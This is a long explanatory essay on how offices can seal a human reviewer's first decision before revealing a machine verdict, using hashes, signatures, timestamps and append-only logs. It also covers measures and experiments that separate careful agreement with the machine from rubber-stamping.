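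Bittensor, the market that Opentensor's paper is about, had a similar problem with copying among the validators it pays to score providers of AI services. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers earned more than honest validators. Bittensor now encrypts the scores for a set period, then reveals them automatically, so no validator can withhold them. According to its documentation, copying still pays if the right scores hardly change, because old ones remain accurate. An official whose model nearly always answers "eligible" could likewise copy it by sealing that answer before seeing the verdict.

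### Who sealed it, and when

Bruno's name inside the hash does not prove that he was at the keyboard, because anyone can type it. A digital signature is better evidence. Bruno's computer signs C with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But if the office's server keeps the secret key for him, the office can sign in his name. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes that people who approve an AI agent's actions hold their own keys.

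A signature alone doesn't prevent backdating. After a complaint in September, the office could write a first decision, have Bruno sign it and date it to April. An outside timestamp prevents this. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the usual method, known as RFC 3161. Bruno's computer sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result and sends it back as a token. The authority learns nothing about the claim, because it never receives the file and the standard forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking its length and type.

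The token proves that C existed before the stated time. The office cannot obtain a token dated April in September unless it runs the timestamping service itself. RFC 3161 allows organisations to do that for internal purposes, but an outsider would then have to trust the office's clock again.

A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time, so a timestamp token for the opened verdict would not prove that the office opened it after Bruno committed. The office can show the order by copying the token for C into the signed message that opens the verdict, because that message cannot have been signed before the token was issued.

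Comparing the times on two tokens is less reliable when the events are close together. Adams and colleagues explain that, unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, the times must differ by more than the sum of their margins of error to show which token came first. If each time is accurate to within a second, tokens for 10:24:03 and 10:24:04 are too close to establish their order without that guarantee.

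### Append-only logs and dropped cases

Bruno could still seal both "eligible" and "not eligible" for the same claim, get a timestamp for each and later open whichever looks better. The office can prevent this with a log that accepts only one first decision per claim and lets nobody remove or replace an entry undetected.

Such a log can use a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. With four commitments, the root is

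H( H(C₁, C₂), H(C₃, C₄) ).

Changing any commitment changes the root. If the office sends the root to an auditor every evening, it cannot alter that day's entries later without detection. Proving that C₃ is in the log takes only C₄ and H(C₁, C₂), because the auditor can compute the root from C₃ and those two hashes. In a log with a million entries, twenty hashes are enough.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Internet Engineering Task Force, 2021) applies the method to website certificates, which vouch for a site's identity. Anyone who has a signed timestamp from a log can demand proof that the log contains the entry, and the specification treats a failure to provide that proof as evidence against the log. Bruno could keep a signed timestamp in case his first decision later disappeared. In a draft of the specification, Laurie adds that people can compare root hashes to detect a log that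 shows them different contents.

A root sent in the evening does not establish the order of events during the day. To establish it, the office could get a separate timestamp for each claim or work in batches. In a batch system, officials would seal all of Monday's first decisions, the office would timestamp one root at five o'clock, and the verdicts would appear on Tuesday. UMA's two phases follow the same principle. Batching means that applicants wait longer and Bruno has to reread each file before making his final decision.

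None of this stops the office from leaving cases out. Suppose that in 30 of 1,000 claims, Bruno's first decision was right but he changed it to match a wrong machine verdict. If the office hands over only the other 970 records, every hash and signature will be valid, and it will look as if the machine never misled him.

Consecutive numbering lets an auditor detect missing records. The office numbers each claim when it arrives, before anyone knows the machine's verdict or Bruno's decision, and enters the number in the log. If the log lists 1,000 claims and the auditor finds only 970 records, the office must produce each missing record or give a good reason for its absence, such as a withdrawn application. If the auditor counts every unexplained gap as a failed review, the office gains nothing by hiding bad cases.

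The office could still process a claim outside the system and never number it. *MemStrata* (2026) describes the same weakness in reports of AI test results. Hashes and complete counts reveal accidental changes and omitted failures, but they cannot stop someone from choosing favourable results outside the system. The auditor therefore needs an independent count to compare with the log, such as the number of decision letters the office posted.

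### How close existing systems come

There appears to be no public account of a deployed review system that uses cryptographic commitments to seal a person's first decision before showing them the machine's verdict. Several projects and proposals include parts of such a system.

*TRUST* comes closest to commit-before-reveal review. Its auditors commit to "pass" or "fail" by hashing the vote with a nonce, then reveal their votes after the deadline. But the purpose is to hide the auditors' votes from one another, and there is no machine verdict to reveal afterwards. The published formula also leaves out the auditor's identity, so unless the software adds it elsewhere, one auditor could copy another's commitment, as UMA's voters could.

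Other designs seal the machine's output. ClawCommit, a small open-source project, records commitments to AI agents' decisions on a blockchain so that operators cannot change those decisions unnoticed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a protected part of the computer hash and sign the AI's assessment of a grant application before releasing it. The human panel then receives the scores and justifications with the application. The panel's final decision goes into a separate record, but this is still verdict-first review, so the log would not show what the panel would have decided alone.

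Schrock's proposal seals the human decision at a later point, when a named person approves an action. A receipt ties the approval to that exact action, with a nonce and a period of validity, and anyone can verify it offline. The receipt is good evidence that the person approved the action, but they may have done so because a machine recommended it.

The gap may exist because an ordinary server meets most offices' own needs. The stronger seal mainly helps outsiders, so an office may see little reason to pay for it unless a regulator or court asks for it.

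### Learning the verdict by another route

Suppose a colleague who has seen the model's output tells Bruno at 10:20 that the claim failed on income. Bruno seals "not eligible" at 10:24. Both commitments open correctly, the signature is his, the timestamps are in order and the log has no gaps. An auditor could not tell from this record whether Bruno had reached that answer alone.

Blum did not have to worry about this, because Alice and Bob both wanted the car and Alice had no reason to tell Bob her number. Bruno works for the office, and both may want the record to show that he often agreed with the machine independently. The office knows the verdict as soon as it computes M, and it can tell Bruno without opening any commitment.

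Separating reviewers from the people who run the model makes a leak less likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers be independent of the team that builds or operates the model, and suggests checking reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest. The office could also have an outside body run the model and hold the verdict until Bruno's commitment arrives, but the applicant would then have to trust that body not to tell Bruno the verdict early.

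## How to tell careful agreement from rubber-stamping in the record

Suppose every seal holds and nobody tells the officials a verdict early. For each claim, the office then has the machine verdict, the first decision and the final decision. Four measures describe how they relate:

- **Agreement before the reveal** is the share of claims on which the first decision matches the machine verdict.
- **Agreement after the reveal** is the same share for the final decision.
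- **Accuracy of the first decision** is the share of first decisions that were right, where somebody has established the true answer.
- **Revision rate** is how often a reviewer who disagreed with the machine switched to its answer. The office needs one rate for the cases where the machine was right and another for those where it was wrong.

A verdict-first log gives only the agreement after the reveal. Spain's 95% was a figure of that kind.

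### What a match between two separate answers is worth

In a hypothetical example, an official named Amara must approve or refuse 1,000 claims. The machine is right on 95% of them, and her first decisions are right on 90%. Their errors are independent, so Amara is as likely to be wrong on a claim the machine gets right as on one it gets wrong.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amara right | 855 | 45 |
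| Amara wrong | 95 | 5 |

Amara and the machine agree on 860 of the 1,000 claims. Both are right on 855 of these and wrong on 5, so one agreed answer in 172 is wrong. An official who copies the machine's verdict agrees with it on all 1,000 claims, but 50 of those answers, or one in 20, are wrong.

### Agreement by luck

Two people who never look at a case can still agree often if one answer is much more common than the other. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching text, describes a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. Two members who each said "appropriate" at random 80% of the time would have agreed on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

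Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

To calculate kappa for Amara, we need to know how common each answer is. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 claims are eligible, and the machine wrongly refuses 25 of those and wrongly approves 25 of the 100 ineligible ones. It then approves 900 in total. Amara gets 90% of each kind right, so she approves 820. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 75.6%, and her kappa is (0.86 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) = 0.43.

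Suppose a fourth official, Dimitri, seals "approve" on every claim. He agrees with the machine on 900 claims, more than Amara does, and his first decisions are also right 90% of the time. But his chance agreement is 90% too, so his kappa is 0.

The difference matters most to applicants whom the machine refuses. Of its 100 refusals, only 75 are correct. If Amara has separately refused the same claim, the refusal is 96% likely to be correct. Dimitri never refuses anyone, so he can't confirm a refusal.

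Kappa is a poor basis for comparing offices with different workloads. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the example of two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%) but had a kappa of only 0.18, because almost all the matches were "yes". With the data rearranged so that the matches were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", the same 88% gave a kappa of 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* adds that the same problem arises if one rater strongly favours one answer. If half of all claims were ineligible, Amara's kappa would be 0.72 instead of 0.43, with no change in her accuracy or the machine's. An office should therefore publish the counts behind its kappa.

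### Which disagreements end in a switch

When a first decision matches the verdict, nobody can tell from the final decision whether the reviewer relied on the machine, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The next measures therefore use only the disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the simplest:

switch fraction = disagreements in which the reviewer switched to the machine's answer / all disagreements.

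This counts good and bad switches alike. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate them with two measures:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to a correct verdict / cases where the first decision was wrong and the machine right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first decisions kept / cases where the first decision was right and the machine wrong.

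RAIR is the revision rate when the machine is right, and 1 − RSR is the revision rate when it is wrong. Bruno's revision on the March deposit would raise his RAIR, because the machine was right that the deposit was wages.

Suppose Amara reopens the file whenever she and the machine disagree. She switches to the machine's answer on 76 of the 95 claims where it is right, and keeps her own on 36 of the 45 where she is right, so her RAIR and RSR are both 80%. In total, she switches on 76 + 9 = 85 of the 140 disagreements, a switch fraction of 61%.

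RAIR and RSR can mislead when read separately. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Among those who got no explanation of the AI's answer, RSR was 71.87% and RAIR 29.59%. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but that seems too generous. An RSR of 71.87% means that participants gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 28.13% of the time, nearly as often as they gave up a wrong answer for correct advice (29.59%). People who switched in about three disagreements out of ten without considering the advice would have produced nearly the same figures.

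Another group saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice 38.87% of the time and to wrong advice 30.55% of the time, which suggests slightly better judgement.

A single score for "appropriate reliance" can hide this problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of trials with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

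### Current practice

Researchers now usually collect a first decision but do not agree on what to calculate from it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, in 20 of which people decided before they saw the AI's advice. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance (RAIR), nine relative self-reliance (RSR) and eight the switch fraction.

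"Over-reliance" is especially ambiguous, and an office could truthfully report any of three rates for Amara. In the older sense that Raees and Papangelis describe, it means ending up with the machine's wrong answer, whatever the first decision was. Amara does this on 14 of the machine's 50 errors, or 28%. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where her first decision was right, which gives 9 of 45, or 20%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis' appendix divides the same nine cases by all 140 disagreements, which gives 6%.

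There is also no established score that officials should reach. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, and seven simulated the AI.

### When following the machine is reasonable

The machine is right in 95 of its 140 disagreements with Amara. If she knew this and could learn nothing more from the files, she would do best to switch every time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) says that deferring to a more accurate AI may be appropriate, but that a person who always defers cannot do better than the AI alone.

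*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares the final decisions with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of their answers. The first decision is what makes the comparison possible. For Amara, the number of correct final decisions is

855 + 95 × RAIR + 45 × RSR = 855 + 76 + 36 = 967.

This beats the machine's 950 and her own 900, but it is hard to do. Even if she kept all 45 answers that she got right and the machine got wrong, she would have to accept more than half of the machine's 95 corrections to beat its score. A stubborn reviewer who is less accurate than the machine makes the results worse than the machine's alone.

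### When the answer is a number

Some reviewers have to estimate an amount. Suppose Bruno puts an applicant's yearly income at €18,000, the machine says €22,000, and he settles on €21,000. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate).

Bruno's weight is 3,000 / 4,000 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means he ignored the machine's figure, a weight of 1 means he adopted it, and a negative weight means he moved away from it. (Raees and Papangelis' appendix prints the fraction upside down.) *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. An average can mislead here too, because a reviewer who ignores half of the verdicts and copies the other half has an average weight of 0.5.

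The weight is undefined if the first estimate equals the machine's, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it is unstable when the two are close. If the machine's estimate had been €18,100 and Bruno had reread the file, found another €500 of income and added it to his estimate, his weight would be 5.

Rosbach and colleagues describe an alternative that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the reviewer moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the machine's figure. But it doesn't show whether the reviewer moved toward the machine's figure or away from it. If Bruno started at €18,000 and the machine's figure was €22,000, he would score 0.25 whether he moved up to €19,000 or down to €16,000.

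In one experiment, researchers used a statistical model to estimate an AI's influence on 28 pathology experts. The experts judged the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with the AI's prediction. The prediction influenced the second estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Some of the change between estimates may reflect how much an expert's judgement varies over two weeks. In a commit-before-reveal protocol, the final decision usually follows within minutes, but a second look can still change an answer. An office could measure this effect by sometimes asking reviewers to look again before showing them the machine's verdict.

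### The patterns that three officials leave

Celia seals her first decisions without opening the files. She knows the office approves about nine claims in ten, so she picks "approve" at random nine times out of ten. She then switches to the machine's answer whenever it differs. Dimitri always seals "approve" and never changes it. Over the same 1,000 claims, the expected results are as follows.

| | Amara | Celia | Dimitri |
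|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the reveal | 86% | 82% | 90% |
| Kappa before the reveal | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| First decisions that were right | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Ineligible claims refused at first, out of 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement after the reveal | 94.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Revision rate when the machine was right (RAIR) | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Revision rate when the machine was wrong (1 − RSR) | 20% | 100% | 0% |
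| Final decisions that were right | 96.7% | 95% | 90% |

Celia and Dimitri each look good on some measures. Celia's agreement before the reveal is only four points below Amara's, she accepts every correction, and 95% of her final decisions are right. Dimitri's first decisions are as accurate as Amara's, and his RSR is 100% because he never changes an answer.

Both of them differ from Amara in kappa and in the number of ineligible claims they refused at first. Each also revised their judgements at the same rate whether the machine was right or wrong. Amara revised hers four times as often when it was right, which she could hardly have done without examining the disputed claims.

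Real reviewers will rarely leave such clean patterns. Celia could raise her kappa above zero with a crude rule, such as refusing every claim with a large deposit, if the machine also tends to refuse those claims.

### When nobody learns the true answer

Applicants may appeal against a wrong refusal, but hardly anyone appeals against a wrong approval, so the office learns the truth about an unrepresentative set of claims. Some questions have no agreed answer, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this makes over-reliance harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgements.

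Without true answers, the office can still calculate agreement, kappa and the switch fraction. Celia would still stand out, because her first decisions match the machine's no better than chance and she always switches. So would Dimitri, who always gives the same answer. Amara's kappa of 0.43 would be evidence that she and the machine had both responded to something in the files, but not that they had responded to the right thing. Her switch fraction of 61% would be hard to interpret, since someone who tossed a slightly weighted coin to decide whether to switch after each disagreement would have the same fraction.

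If the office knows the machine's error rate from an earlier test on similar claims, it can also estimate Amara's. On a yes-or-no question, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong. With a machine error rate *m* of 5% and a disagreement rate *d* of 14%, her error rate *r* must be between 9% and 19%. If their errors are independent, then

*d* = *r*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *r*), so *r* = (*d* − *m*) / (1 − 2*m*) = 0.09 / 0.90 = 10%,

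which is correct. But the same formula gives Dimitri an error rate of 5.6%, when the true rate is 10%. He and the machine wrongly approve the same 25 claims, so their errors are not independent, and the formula makes him look better than Amara.

With a third judge, the office doesn't even need the machine's error rate. Suppose Bruno also seals a first decision on each claim. Amara agrees with the machine on 86% of claims and with Bruno on 78%, and Bruno agrees with the machine on 81.5%. Give each judge a score *s* = 1 − 2 × error rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin. If the errors are independent, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the two judges' scores:

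- Amara and the machine: 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72
- Amara and Bruno: 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56
- Bruno and the machine: 2 × 0.815 − 1 = 0.63

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Amara's score: 0.72 × 0.56 / 0.63 = 0.64. Her score is therefore 0.8 and her error rate is 10%. The same steps give error rates of 15% for Bruno and 5% for the machine. But if all three tend to get the same claims wrong, they will agree more often and the calculated error rates will be too low.

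It is safer to have a senior panel decide a random sample of claims without seeing the earlier answers. The panel will find errors fastest among the disagreements, where at least one answer is wrong, but it should also check some agreements for mistakes that the reviewer and the machine share.

### How many claims it takes

A reviewer who always gives in to the machine is quick to spot. Amara switches in 61% of disagreements, so the chance that she would switch in ten consecutive ones is 0.61¹⁰, or less than 1%. Celia would reach ten disagreements in about 55 claims and switch in all of them. Those ten switches would show that her review changed none of the ten outcomes, though they would not prove that she was careless.

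Smaller differences need far more claims. If two officials have true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on some measure, the number of cases needed from each is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none.

| Measure | Rates to separate | Claims per official |
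|---|---|---|
| First decisions that were right | 90% and 82% | about 290 |
| Agreement before the reveal | 86% and 82% | about 1,300 |
| RSR | 80% and 60% | about 1,750 |

The first two rows compare Amara with Celia. Knowing the true answers cuts the number of claims by more than three quarters. RSR is expensive because it uses only cases where the machine was wrong and the official right. The formula asks for about 79 of those, and they turn up in only 4.5% of claims. (These figures assume that each official gets different claims. Fewer will usually do if both judge the same ones.)

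Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the cases. Their AI was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but wrong on half of those they chose to show participants. This made errors common enough to study, but the accuracy of the final decisions therefore does not carry over to normal use. Each participant saw only eight wrong answers from the AI. Someone who was right at first on half of those would have an RSR based on four cases, which is enough for comparing large groups but not for rating one person. An office doesn't know in advance which live claims its machine will get wrong, so it would have to plant cases with known answers.

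### Running the protocol on a sample

An office that cannot use the full protocol for every claim can use it on a random sample. A computer randomly selects claims as they arrive, before anyone opens the files, and the log records each result. Officials must not be able to swap a sampled claim for an easier one.

Suppose ten officials each decide 2,000 claims a year and the office samples 5%. That gives 1,000 sampled claims, 100 per official. If agreement before the reveal is 86%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the office and 7 for each official. The sample is large enough to estimate the office's agreement rate but not to rank its staff. The margin depends almost entirely on the number of sampled claims, so a much larger office would not need a much larger sample.

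The office may want to sample more of the claims that the machine refused, but it then has to weight the results. Amara agrees with 70% of the machine's refusals and 87.8% of its approvals. In a sample with 100 of each, her raw agreement would be 79%. But only a tenth of all claims are machine refusals, so the correct figure is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 87.8% = 86%. Weighting does not remove the hint that officials get about the verdict from such a mix.

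Random selection ensures that the sampled claims resemble the others, but officials may still treat them differently because they can easily recognise a sampled claim by the missing verdict on the screen. Suppose Celia works as carefully as Amara on the sampled 5% and copies the verdict on the rest. Judging by the sample, she corrects 36 of the machine's 50 errors in every 1,000 claims, but over her whole workload she corrects about two per 1,000.

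An honest official's results on the sample may not carry over to the other 95% of claims either. The sample measures how well officials judge when they have to decide first. On the other claims they still see the machine's verdict first, which can anchor their judgement, so they may perform quite differently.

The office can avoid this by withholding the verdict on every claim and finding out the true answer, which takes the most work, for only a random sample. If it chooses the sample after the final decision, officials cannot know which claims the panel will check. If withholding every verdict would take too long, the panel should also check a random set of the ordinary claims. In Celia's case, it would find that she missed 14 of every 50 machine errors in the sample and all 50 among the ordinary claims.

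## How much seeing the verdict first changes a reviewer's judgement

Requiring officials to decide before they see the verdict gives them more work, so an office will want to know what the benefit is. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of experiment. In an experiment on order, everybody sees the machine's answer, some from the start and the rest only after making a first decision. In an experiment on help, some people see the machine's answer and the rest never do.

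The distinction matters because a commit-before-reveal protocol produces two decisions. Bruno makes the first without help, so experiments on help suggest how much that decision would change if he saw the verdict first. Experiments on order compare the final decisions, which are the ones that affect applicants.

### The same answer, shown earlier or later

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen had people estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Some never saw an algorithm's estimate, some saw it from the start, and some estimated once before seeing it and again afterwards. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that the people who estimated twice were the most accurate. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, call the gain marginal. They add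 that an earlier experiment of Fogliato's, with a similar design, found no anchoring and no difference in performance.

To test designs that interrupt the user's thinking, Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers pictures of meals. The workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. One condition had no AI. Two showed a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the other three, workers had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or decide before seeing it.

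Taken together, the last three designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but people still followed some. Only one of the three had people decide first, so the pooled result is weak evidence about that design alone. Agudo and colleagues report that people who decided first did better on the wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's answer first. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit also went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking, so the officials who most need the protocol might benefit least from it.

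Fogliato and colleagues had nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI produced a confidence score for the presence of each finding and flagged those scored at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a first decision on every finding before seeing it, and could then revise their decisions.

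The first group accepted 71% of the flagged findings and the second 65%. The AI flagged about 145 findings per radiologist, so the gap is about nine findings each. If order made no difference, a gap this large in the same direction would still occur about 7% of the time. The experiment covered thousands of findings but few radiologists, and the result would have been the same if eight of them happened to be more sceptical than the other eleven.

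The flagging threshold provides better evidence. Findings that the AI rated at 60–65% confidence had a triangle and those at 55–59% did not, although the ratings were nearly the same. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 percentage points. For those who decided first, the figures were 40% and 25%, a jump of 15 points. A statistical model estimated the two jumps at 24 and 11 points, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The triangle evidently influenced radiologists beyond the effect of the confidence figure printed beside it.

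The eight who decided first revised only 70 of their 10,560 decisions. Most of their decisions already matched the AI's, so they had little reason to change them, but they revised only about 5% of those that did not match.

In 47 of the 70 revisions, a radiologist accepted a flagged finding after first passing it over. The AI flagged about 1,160 findings across the eight radiologists, so those revisions raised their acceptance rate from roughly 61% before the reveal to 65% after it. The group that saw the flags from the start accepted 71%. By this rough estimate, seeing the flags raised acceptance by ten points when they were visible from the start and by four when they appeared after a first decision, although the two groups were different people.

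Deciding first did not make the final decisions more accurate. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings, the verdict-first group on 91% and the group that decided first on 90%. Deciding first also did not take longer, which surprised Fogliato and colleagues. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, but individual radiologists ranged from about one minute to over six, so a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

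When they disagreed with the AI, radiologists who had decided before seeing its answer were less likely to want a colleague's opinion than those who had seen it from the start. They also found the AI less useful. An office that has reviewers decide first and relies on disagreements to prompt a second look may have to require one.

Agudo and colleagues focused on wrong advice. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty in three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that pointed towards the same verdict, five clearly and two less clearly. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high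 or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, and nobody told the participants how reliable it was.

Of the 150 people, 76 saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement. The other 74 judged first and then confirmed or modified the assessment. In this experiment and a second one, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it before judging.

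This is weaker evidence about order than it seems. When participants made their judgements, one group had seen wrong advice and the other had seen none, so comparing those judgements tests the effect of advice rather than order. Both groups had seen the same wrong advice only at the step where they confirmed or modified the assessment. Each participant also saw only one wrong assessment, straight after two correct ones, which may have made it unusually persuasive.

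### With the machine's answer or without it

Experiments in which a machine helps the reviewer have found much larger differences. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) recruited 410 online annotators to label quotes from group conversations. The main set had 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about vaccination and community support during the pandemic, and 20 possible labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without suggestions, and others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4.

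The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover suggestions shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, and as answers already highlighted on the form. People evidently still accepted most of the suggestions when told they came from an AI. Suggestions from another model, Llama, had a smaller effect, with an overlap of 65% when three of five had to agree.

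The effect on a single label could be large. Without help, annotators found four quotes in which people spoke of basing their vaccination decisions on data, but with GPT-4's suggestions they found 19, enough to change a researcher's account of why people got vaccinated.

Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without them, though some of the extra time went on a question about how good the suggestions were. With the suggestions, they felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as without them. Neither their confidence nor the checks would have revealed that the labels had changed.

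Some of the shift may have been an improvement, since a suggestion can remind people of a label they overlooked among the 20 available. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to check this against, only the majority view of other annotators, and the labels were often open to interpretation.

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) report a result with the same ambiguity in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, which describes how their company, Anoki, reviews AI-generated product ads. AI models look for defects in each scene, such as a garbled label or a strap of the wrong colour, and people decide whether the product looks right. On the same 60 ads, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the AI's findings and in 26% when they could not. One reviewer who saw the ads both ways, about two weeks apart, marked 57% with the findings and 19% without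 them.

Only two people worked without the findings, and one of them seems to have got tired. That reviewer's median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes in the first third of the session to 1.5 in the last, and the share of scenes they marked fell from 25% to 12%. Haste does not explain the whole gap, because even when reviewers without the findings spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad, they marked only 35% of scenes, against 65% for the same ads with findings. The screen also made it easy to agree, since a thumbs up copied the AI's finding into the reviewer's answer.

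Agarwaal and colleagues cannot say how many of the extra marks were right, because nobody established the true answers for these ads. Their figures allow a rough estimate. On 120 other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing any AI output, the AI flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes (90%) and 30 of 91 sound ones (33%). On the 60 ads it flagged 68% of scenes. If its error rates were the same there, the share *p* of defective scenes follows from

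0.90*p* + 0.33(1 − *p*) = 0.68,

which gives about 60%. That is close to what reviewers marked with the findings on screen, and would mean that reviewers working alone missed most of the defects. But the AI may simply have raised more false alarms on these ads, and the estimate depends on only 29 known defects.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) simulated court work for which the researchers had established the correct answers, and found that help from an AI made people more accurate. The study used debt cases in Los Angeles in which the creditor asks to win because the debtor has not responded. Court staff have to check over a dozen legal requirements and spend about four minutes on each case. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, so staff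 can miss defects even when they have no AI to defer to.

After training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. In half of the 408 reviews, the student had an AI assistant that judged each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on.

Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and were about 26% faster. The gains were largest where the task was to find a fact. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment, and from 86% to 95% on the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt.

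These gains do not show that the students reviewed carefully, because the assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. A student who copied every recommendation would have gained about 4.3 of the 5.3 points. Students with the assistant beat both the assistant and the unaided students on six of the seven requirements, which is better evidence that they checked its recommendations, though the margin over the assistant could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues also found that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students had avoided.

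No group of students saw the recommendations only after deciding, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have helped as much at that point. An office that withheld the recommendations until reviewers had decided could also lose the time savings.

### When influenced labels become the answer key

Developers often measure a model's accuracy by comparing its answers with labels from people, known as reference labels. If those people saw the model's answers first, the comparison is partly between the model and itself.

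Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average against labels from people who had worked alone, but the same answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

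Using a different model for the suggestions may not solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as the reference, Llama scored 0.62, well above its score against labels from unaided people. The two models evidently shared something that the annotators did not, so labels influenced by one model could inflate the other's score.

Labels influenced by a machine's verdict can even make the worse of two models look better. Suppose the benefit office, whose current machine is right on 95% of claims, is considering a replacement that is always right. The office tests both machines against the decisions of Amara, who examines the files, and Celia, who switches to the current machine's answer whenever it differs from hers.

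| Reference labels | Current machine's score | Perfect machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 95% | 100% |
| Celia's final decisions | 100% | 95% |
| Amara's final decisions | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| Amara's first decisions | 86% | 90% |

Celia's final decisions contain all 50 of the current machine's errors per 1,000 claims, so scoring against them counts the perfect machine's correct answers on those claims as errors. Amara makes mistakes, so scoring against her first decisions makes both machines look worse than they are, but still ranks them correctly. Her final decisions also rank them correctly and give scores closer to the truth, but the perfect machine's lead shrinks from 5 points to 2.2.

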